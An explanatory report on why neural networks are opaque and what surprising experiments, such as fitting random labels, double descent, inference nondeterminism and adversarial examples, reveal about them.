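# How surprising experimental results inform understanding of opaque machine learning systems

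## Opaque models and surprising results

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behavior from data, not from handwritten rules for tasks such as recognizing a cat or finishing a sentence. Engineers choose a general form for the program, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until it does the task well. The finished model is often opaque, meaning that people can read every one of its numbers and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Much of what researchers know about such models therefore comes from experiments, including many with unexpected results. For instance, researchers found that image classifiers could memorize randomly assigned labels, and that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. A surprising result may reveal little about the model, however, because the surprise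 can also come from a faulty test or an unfounded expectation.

### Networks and training

The opaque models in this report are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function that acts roughly like a threshold. The result goes to the neurons of the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Engineers fix the arrangement of the neurons in advance, so two networks with the same arrangement differ only in their parameters, which can determine whether a network is a useful classifier or outputs noise.

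Training is the search for good parameters. In the standard version, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out step by step, researchers start with training data: examples paired with correct labels, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. A loss function turns the gap between the network's answer and the correct label into a single number, the loss. One common choice is the squared difference between the two. The parameters start at random values. The training procedure then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

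$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is the value of one weight at step $n$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight $w = 1$ and computes $wx$, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared loss is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves from 1 to 2.6. The network now outputs 5.2, and the loss is 0.64. Training a real network repeats this for a vast number of weights and examples.

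A low loss on the training data is weak evidence of success, since a network might have memorized the answers. Researchers therefore measure how well the trained network does on test data, a separate set of examples held back from training. Its performance on examples outside the training data is called generalization.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a stretch of text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the largest have billions or even trillions of parameters and repeat this prediction task trillions of times during training. Researchers who want to change a trained model usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition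 to them. The addition is a matrix, or grid of numbers, and is called "low-rank" because it is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two matrices that are 8 numbers wide hold a total of 65,536 trainable values, compared with nearly 17 million in the layer itself.

### Opacity without secrecy

Some programs are black boxes only because their owners keep them private. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. A neural network can be opaque even when its makers publish every parameter. Researchers can also record the activation (the output) of each internal component while the model handles a particular prompt. Yet, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers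 don't add up to an explanation", and they are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

Philosophers worked on this problem before neural networks became its main example. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined epistemic opacity while writing about scientific simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing and justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. Humphreys had scale and speed in mind, because no human can examine and justify every step of a large computation. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a further difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass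 of water would produce a mountain of tape, and a reader would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

The definition's main weakness is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large stages of a computation, there are few of them and a scientist may know them well enough, so the computation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better, because a person could work through every step of a small network by hand and still not understand why it gets the right answer. The definition also makes opacity a matter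 of degree, so an experiment can reduce it without removing it.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a person might lack about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Creel argues that any of these can exist without the others. For example, cosmic rays flip stored bits in telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt their data, and someone could not detect this fault from even a perfect knowledge of the algorithm and the code. Similarly, when the records behind a risk score for defendants are biased, the fault lies in how the police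 made arrests and not in the program's code.

Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if one could slow it down and inspect each step. Creel considers this standard too easy to meet, because the execution of any program can in principle be traced. Given the weights and an input image, one could follow every neuron's response through the layers and predict the final classification, but still not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed. Part of the problem is that two algorithms are involved. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights, and they know it in full. But the learned algorithm, which classifies the images and which nobody wrote, lacks functional transparency.

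### The trained function and the learning process

Someone can know a learning algorithm in full without understanding what it does. Stein and Raidl use "prediction opacity" for ignorance of what a trained network has learned from the world, and "learning opacity" for failure to understand how the weights change during training and the phenomena that appear along the way. The two call for different experiments. Researchers can study a finished classifier's errors without knowing how it was trained, but to explain why a network began to generalize late in training, they need to study the training itself.

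Learning opacity is odd because a researcher who has the code, the settings and the training data has a complete and accurate representation of the learning process. Other scientists lack this kind of access; a meteorologist, for example, never has the exact state of the atmosphere. On Stein and Raidl's account, the researcher still can't tell roughly what will happen without running the calculation, and can't steer it. They trace this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

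One is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a textbook formula from population biology, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. Starting from 0.51, it gives about 0.53 after ten rounds; starting from 0.52, it gives about 0.996. For networks, they cite experiments in which researchers changed only one setting of the random distribution that supplies the initial weights. In one comparison, the network trained successfully with one setting and failed to train at all with the other. In another study, with a particular activation function, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. This sensitivity is looser than the formula's because it concerns the distribution and not the exact weights drawn from it. Stein and Raidl concede that whether networks count as sensitive depends on how small a change has to be to qualify as small.

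They add feedback and dependence on the training data. The update rule above shows this feedback, since the slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and each step therefore changes the conditions for the next step everywhere in the network. Since training could hardly work without these features, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. They are right to be tentative, because in their own example of feedback in nature, a population of predators and prey, they note that ecologists can write equations for the two populations but not for the fate of each animal. Similarly, the path of a single weight might stay unpredictable while coarser regularities, such as how test error changes with the size of the network, remain open to study.

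### Behavioral and internal experiments

Researchers can look for such regularities in two broad ways. In a behavioral experiment, they vary the model's inputs or its training and record only its outputs. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016 and that Creel discusses, is a small example. Suppose a network reads patient records and returns a diagnosis such as flu. LIME queries the network without examining its neurons and fits a simple linear formula to its answers, so that a doctor can see which entries in the record weighed most in this diagnosis.

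An internal experiment measures or alters the values computed inside the model. Quanta Magazine describes one in which researchers give a language model one prompt, record the activations of certain components, and then paste those activations into the model while it processes a second prompt. If the answer to the second prompt changes to reflect the first prompt, those components affect the answer. Researchers have used this technique to locate where a model stores particular facts.

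Researchers who can inspect a model's internals may still not get a clear answer. Even with strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, they can sometimes change what the model does with that concept by editing a different part. In some experiments, switching off a component has led others to take over its function, so an important component can seem unimportant when it is removed. Behavioral experiments avoid these complications but do not reveal the mechanism, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence about inputs and outputs alone can ever explain a model.

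### What makes a result surprising

Both kinds of experiment can contradict what people believed beforehand, but not every contradiction teaches anything. In *The Argument from Surprise*, Currie (2017) gives two conditions under which a scientific investigation is potentially productive in this way. The first is that its results can conflict with epistemic expectations, which are based on what people think they know. The second is that these expectations concern a wide range of subjects, so a conflict gives reason to reconsider beliefs about much more than the case at hand. A surprising result is therefore one that actually conflicts with such expectations.

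Currie's account does not turn on psychology alone, and it is easy to see why it should not. An engineer who loads the wrong file may be astonished by a network's terrible score, but no general belief about networks is at stake. Conversely, a researcher may have privately suspected for years that a standard theory would fail for large networks. When the experiment bears this out, the researcher feels nothing much, and the result conflicts with the theory all the same. What counts is a relation between the outcome and a claim that people had reason to hold, and others can check that relation without asking how anybody felt. (Currie extends the account to computer simulations, which is more contentious.)

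Readers can check whether a result was surprising only if the expectation is on record. *Advancing Science by Designing for Surprise* treats inventing a hypothesis after seeing the data, and then presenting the finding as expected, as a vice because it erases the surprise. For any surprising result about an opaque model, it is therefore worth asking who expected what, what else could have produced the result, and what the proposed explanation predicted that nobody had yet seen.

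Language models often produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always takes the most probable next word. This is surprising because that rule should produce the same text every time, for any model. Before drawing conclusions about the model, one has to consider the hardware and software that run it. Engineers' usual suspect was the combination of rounding and parallel computation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits, and graphics chips perform many operations at once in an order that may vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a simple control in which the company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, with all the rounding and parallel work in place, and got results that were identical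 to the last bit.

Rounding contributed to the variation but could not fully explain it. The main cause, according to a passage highlighted by the programmer Willison (2025), is that server load varies. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and busy servers form larger ones. Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting tiny difference in the last digits is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable words. If this explanation was right, rewriting the computation to keep the order the same for every batch size should eliminate the variation. Before the researchers made this change, a thousand requests to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. Afterward, all thousand texts were identical, which showed that the variation came from how the servers ran the model and not from the model's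 parameters.

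## Networks that fit random labels, and double descent

Statisticians long expected a model flexible enough to memorize its training data to do badly on new data. A standard textbook by Hastie and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Yet large neural networks often reach zero training error and generalize well. Experiments made this conflict hard to ignore by showing that networks that generalize well can also memorize meaningless labels, and that test error can fall a second time as a model grows beyond the size it needs to memorize its training data.

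### The tradeoff between bias and variance

The expectation has a mathematical basis. Suppose researchers measure ten noisy points on a curve and fit a polynomial to them. A straight line will miss the curve's bends whichever ten points they happen to draw. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten points, noise included, so a fresh set of ten would produce a very different polynomial. For squared error, the average error at an input $x$ splits exactly into three terms:

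$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x)] + \sigma^2$$

Here $f$ is the true curve, $\hat f$ is the fitted one, $y$ is a new measurement and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The averages are over the training sets the researchers might have drawn and the noise in the new measurement. The first term is the squared bias, which is large for the straight line. The second is the variance, which is large for the ninth-degree polynomial. Extra flexibility usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so textbooks draw test error as a U, with the best model somewhere in the middle. The equation implies a U only with the further assumption that variance keeps rising as models become more flexible.

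Learning theorists reached a similar view by bounding the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Their bounds depend on the capacity of the whole class of models that training might return, meaning how well the class can fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of an experiment:

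$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_r\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

A class of models $\mathcal H$ can be scored by how well it fits random labels. Each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$ gets a label $r_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and the score of the model $h$ in $\mathcal H$ that best fits these labels is averaged over many rounds of flips. A rigid class scores near 0, and its training error is then a good guide to its error on new data. A class that contains a model for every sequence of flips scores 1. The bound still holds in that case, but it is useless because it allows any possible gap between training error and error on new data.

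### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful networks really have that much capacity. It was already plausible that the networks could represent a memorizing function. The paper proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For the 50,000 small images they used, that is about 102,000 weights, and their networks had more than a million. But training might never find the weights that memorize the labels, in which case it could reach only a much smaller class of models than the network can represent.

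They therefore trained each network twice, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly with unchanged training settings, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. The researchers write that intuition suggested training on random labels would fail or slow down substantially, since there was nothing to learn. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the usual safeguards against overfitting turned off.

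| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the last column shows that the networks learned nothing useful from random labels. A bigger Inception network also fitted 95.2% of the random labels on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, though nobody had tuned the network's settings for the task.

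The two runs differ only in their labels, so the random labels serve as a control. The small Inception network had a gap between training and test error of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation based only on the network's design, its size and the training procedure would have to predict the same gap in both runs, so it can't account for the difference. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this also refutes the idea that training reaches only a small class of models. If it did, the gap would have been small with random labels too, and since test error was bound to be high, training error would also have been high.

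The table is also evidence that size does not explain why some networks generalize better than others. Its largest network, a plain one, scored 33 points below Inception on the true labels, even though both fit their training data perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues next considered regularization, or techniques that discourage a model from overfitting. They switched off data augmentation (training on cropped and recolored copies of each image), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly disabling neurons during training). Small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but stayed far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. AlexNet with weight decay was the one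 exception to the general ease of memorizing, as it failed to converge on random labels.

They also replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The networks fitted every such training set perfectly, while their test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate noise levels, the networks therefore learned the remaining pattern while memorizing the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that this creates a further problem for bounds on the gap between training and test error. If even the best possible classifier would disagree with a tenth of the labels, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it sees, so no valid bound on its gap can be lower.

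*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) found that networks learn real data and noise differently, and tend to pick up simple patterns before they memorize. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained an image network on random labels and then fine-tuned it on new images. The first stage sometimes helped, so the network had evidently learned something about the images even though the labels were meaningless. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

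### Double descent

If zero training error is compatible with good generalization, test error may not keep rising along the right-hand side of the U. Belkin and colleagues examined this in 2019, in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias-variance trade-off*, by plotting test error against the number of parameters for several kinds of model. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, test error first fell and then rose, as expected, until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, a point Belkin and colleagues call the interpolation threshold. Past that point, test error fell again, sometimes below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this curve double descent and found it in small neural networks, collections of decision trees and linear regression.

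Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They saw test error rise and then fall again as they made networks larger and as they trained them for longer. In some conditions, adding training data made a network worse. Wilson shows a similar curve for ResNet-18, a standard image network, as its layers become wider.

Double descent is much older than its name. Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, with further examples in 1990, 1991 and 1993, so some researchers had seen the second descent three decades before others found it surprising. Loog and colleagues published *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* a year after Belkin's paper. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), Belkin and colleagues later found curves with any number of peaks, depending on how the data and the learning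 algorithm interact.

### A linear example with 100 data points

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n = 100$ data points, each with $p$ inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance 1. Least squares finds the $p$ coefficients that fit best. With fewer than 100 inputs, there is one best set of coefficients. With more than 100, infinitely many sets fit the data perfectly, and a common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Zhang and colleagues show that the standard training procedure reaches this solution in a linear model if the coefficients start at zero.

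Fitting converts noise in the outputs into errors in the coefficients. Along each independent direction in the data, the fit divides the noise by a number $s$, called a singular value, that measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. The expected squared error in the coefficients is therefore the sum of $1/s^2$ over the directions. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables and the linear model is correct, the average of that sum over random datasets has a simple form:

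$$\text{variance} = \frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \ (p < n-1), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \ (p > n+1)$$

Near $p = n$, some directions almost always have tiny singular values, so fitting the noise takes enormous coefficients. With $n = 100$, the average test error is infinite when $p$ is 99, 100 or 101. With many more inputs than data points, the singular values are all large and the noise adds little error.

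The error also includes bias, which is zero below the peak. Above it, 100 data points determine only the part of the true coefficients that lies in 100 of the $p$ dimensions. The minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero, which on average loses a fraction $1 - n/p$ of the true coefficients' squared length. The table assumes that this squared length is 1 and leaves out the noise in the new measurement, which would add 1 to every row. The last column comes from a large-sample formula for ridge regression, which penalizes the squared coefficients, with the penalty set to its best strength.

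| Inputs $p$ | Variance | Squared bias | Total | Total with ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The total has a clear second descent, but at 1,000 inputs the fitted model is still slightly worse than one that ignores the inputs and always predicts zero, which would have a total of exactly 1. The fitted model's coefficients are close to zero, so its variance is low, but it misses most of the pattern along with most of the noise. The second descent produces a good model only if the extra inputs carry useful information. They do in Wilson's own linear demonstration, where each input is a noisy copy of the answer, so adding inputs helps average out the noise.

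The formula also explains the finding that more data can hurt. With 110 inputs and 50 data points, the total is about 1.4. Doubling the data to 100 points moves the model next to the peak and raises the total to 11.2.

Regularization removes the peak in this example. A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ replaces the factor $1/s$ with $s/(s^2+\lambda)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, so tiny singular values can no longer amplify the noise without limit. With the best penalty, the total is about $(\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1)/(2\gamma)$, where $\gamma = p/n$. This rises smoothly with $\gamma$ and is about 0.62 at the old threshold, $\gamma = 1$. The peak therefore comes from exactly fitting noise when there is only one way to do it, and it can be avoided even with as many parameters as data points.

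### What the number of parameters measures

Some statisticians doubt that double descent contradicts the U. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran the experiments that Belkin and colleagues had done on models other than neural networks, and examined what changed along the horizontal axis. Decision trees are the easiest case. A tree sorts examples into groups called leaves through a series of questions about them, and Belkin and colleagues made it more complex by allowing more leaves. But a tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so they added parameters past that point by averaging the predictions of more and more full-grown trees.

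Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as the number of leaves increased with the number of trees fixed. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, the error fell and did not rise again. The peak appeared where the plot switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or eliminate it. The double descent of trees is therefore an artifact of joining two different curves end to end. They found the same in boosting, which trains small trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

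Curth and colleagues argue that linear regression also has such a switch, though a hidden one. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is mathematically the same as condensing the $p$ inputs into $n$ combinations and running ordinary least squares on those. The model with 1,000 inputs in the example above still fits only 100 coefficients to the outputs, and the other 900 dimensions only affect which combinations it uses. Curth and colleagues propose a measure of the effective number of parameters a model uses when it predicts on new inputs. When they plot test error against this measure, the double descent curves become U-shaped again.

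This is persuasive for the models they studied, and it shows that the number of parameters was a poor measure of complexity. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover deep learning, where widening a single network can still produce the peak without any obvious change in the kind of model. Wilson offers a related measure for networks, effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which changing the weights would sharply raise the loss. For ResNet-18, it rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test loss. He concedes that this kind of measure can change when one rewrites the same network in different parameters, so it can't be the whole explanation.

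### Whether older theory was enough

Wilson argues more broadly that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He says a model will behave like Zhang and colleagues' networks if it combines great flexibility with a mild preference for simple solutions. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of each term. This model uses the low powers to fit a simple trend, and generalizes, but it can also fit pure noise by using the high powers. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that predates the deep learning boom, also reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10, so the behavior isn't peculiar to neural networks.

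He also argues that theorists already had bounds that allow for it. The simplest assigns every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before anyone sees the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the error rate on new data and $\hat R$ the error rate on the $n$ training examples. If shorter computer files get larger weights, $\log(1/P(h))$ is roughly the length of the model's compressed file in bits, times 0.69. The bound therefore depends on how far one can compress the model that training actually produced, and the size of the class doesn't matter.

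With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees that a model that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an error rate on new images at most 24 percentage points above its training error. But a model that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information, because random labels can't be compressed. The square root then exceeds 1, and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound therefore separates the two cases, which capacity measures fail to do. It can also be reasonably tight in practice. Wilson cites a calculation by Lotfi and colleagues which guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

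Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that Wilson's explanation still has a gap. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, and they hold whatever the world is like. Wilson appeals instead to the simplicity of a single model, which depends on the code used to describe it, since a model with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that this kind of simplicity leads to good generalization without an assumption about the data. The compression bounds come closest, but they are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code.

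The bound is a sound theorem, and it guarantees a small gap once a network has turned out to be compressible. But it gives no reason to expect that training on photographs will produce a compressible network. Wilson's explanation is that neural networks and real-world data both favor simple patterns. This may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, and he says it is an open question why larger networks seem to favor simplicity more strongly.

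### Explanations from training and from the data

The training procedure may be the source of this preference. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), double descent is believed to result from implicit bias, the tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. The clearest example is a preference for the minimum-norm solution. Yet Zhang and colleagues had already found that a small norm doesn't reliably predict good generalization. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting a linear model, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

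Wilson reports a more direct test by Chiang and colleagues, who replaced the usual training procedure with drawing random weights repeatedly until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as conventionally trained ones. Training may still improve generalization, but the particular path it takes can't be necessary. Wilson suggests that, among all the weights that fit the data, those that generalize well occupy far more of the space of possible weights. The question remains open, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still put training dynamics at the center of the theory they hope for.

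The other candidate is the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, object that classical theory allows data to follow any probability distribution, including ones that make learning hard, whereas photographs have a particular structure. Brightness changes slowly across the surface of an object and abruptly at its edge, and the statistics of this pattern are much the same at every magnification. The paper cites photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, in which contrast decreased with fineness of detail according to a power law. Functions with a small norm are also smooth, so a preference for them would suit photographs. Batterman and Woodward expect networks to do worse on data without this structure.

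In the random-label experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, and generalization disappeared. The network was still biased toward the same functions, but that bias can help only if it matches the relation between the inputs and the answers. This suggests that describing a helpful feature of the data is not interchangeable with describing a restriction on the functions the network can learn, although a referee objected that any such feature could be redescribed that way.

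Researchers still disagree about how general that match is. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues' finding that even networks designed for images have a useful bias for very different data, such as tables of numbers. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that a common type of network has a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but an inadequate one for tables. If Teney and colleagues are right, there may be no single reason why networks generalize, and researchers will have to work out which biases suit which kinds of data.

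### The networks and the theory

The random-label experiment showed that ordinary training can make the same network memorize or generalize, depending on the labels, so any explanation of the network's success must take the data into account. Double descent is less informative about networks in particular, since it also occurs in linear regression, and its appearance in decision trees depended on how the researchers drew the graph. Jeffares and van der Schaar have since argued that puzzles of this kind are mainly useful for improving broader theories.

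The surprise revealed at least as much about how people had read the theory as about the networks. The results refuted no theorem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress. The classical theory gives the conditions that guarantee a small gap for every possible distribution of data, and a network outside those conditions may generalize well or badly. Many researchers had treated the absence of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. Others had not, and Wilson quotes the physicist David MacKay, who observed in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points.

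## Adversarial examples

Test error measures a network's average performance, so a network with a low test error can still misclassify an image that differs only slightly from one it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every image they tried, a change that people could hardly see but that made the network give a wrong answer. Many of these altered images, which they called adversarial examples, also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them, so the failure was not just an accident of one network. Researchers have since attributed the errors to the arithmetic of adding up many inputs, patterns in the data that people can't see, and flaws in individual networks.

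### The smallest change that fools a network

Szegedy and colleagues stated two expectations. A network that generalizes well should withstand small changes to its input, because a tiny change can't turn one kind of object into another. And if some changes did fool a network, one would naturally expect those specific changes to be accidents of its training run that wouldn't fool other networks.

Their method turned training around by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network $f$ answer $l$:

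$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search that balances the size of the change against the loss for the label $l$. They altered a varied set of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and the network then labeled every one an ostrich.

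The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's accuracy far more than the size of the change. In a control test, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when random noise made them hardly readable to people. Changes less than a tenth as large, but chosen to fool a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

To test the second expectation, they split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each half. They then altered test images to make the first network misclassify them, and tested the second network on the same altered images. The table gives error rates and the size of each change, measured as a standard deviation with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

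| Change to the test images | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Made for the first network, 0.06 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Made for the first network, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 43% |

At their original size, the changes had only a small effect on the second network. Enlarging them raised its error to 43%, while random noise of the same size barely changed it. The two networks had no training images in common, so the quirks of one training set can't explain the result.

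Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in "pockets" too rare for a test set to contain, yet so densely scattered that one lies near every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The product of the limits for the eight layers is about 790,000. This allows for adversarial examples, but it does not show that they exist or explain why they fool other networks.

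### Many small shifts in the same direction

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are instead too linear. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. An adversary who can change each input by at most $\epsilon$ does best to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. The score then rises by

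$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and each input changes by 0.007, an input shifts the score by only 0.00007 on average, but the shifts add up to about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a gibbon, this change multiplies those odds by more than 30,000.

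The same arithmetic explains why random noise has little effect on the score. If the sign of each change is random, most of the shifts cancel, and with every weight of size 0.01 the score typically moves by about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied this idea to deep networks by treating the loss $J$ as approximately linear near the image. They measured its slope with respect to each pixel value and took a single step:

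$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store, this step made the image network GoogLeNet classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, a change of 0.25 was visible but left the digits readable. With that change, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of test images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

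Such a crude linear approximation would be unlikely to work so well if strong nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when they moved an image further in the harmful direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which means adversarial examples are not confined to small pockets.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether adversarial examples exploit the quirks of individual networks. If they did, averaging many networks should remove them, but an average of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples. Training on randomly noisy images barely helped either. Training on adversarial examples, now called adversarial training, reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

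On this account, an adversarial example fools several networks because they all learn roughly the same linear classifier from the same task. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a strongly nonlinear network, the rate was only 54.3% when both it and the deep network were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

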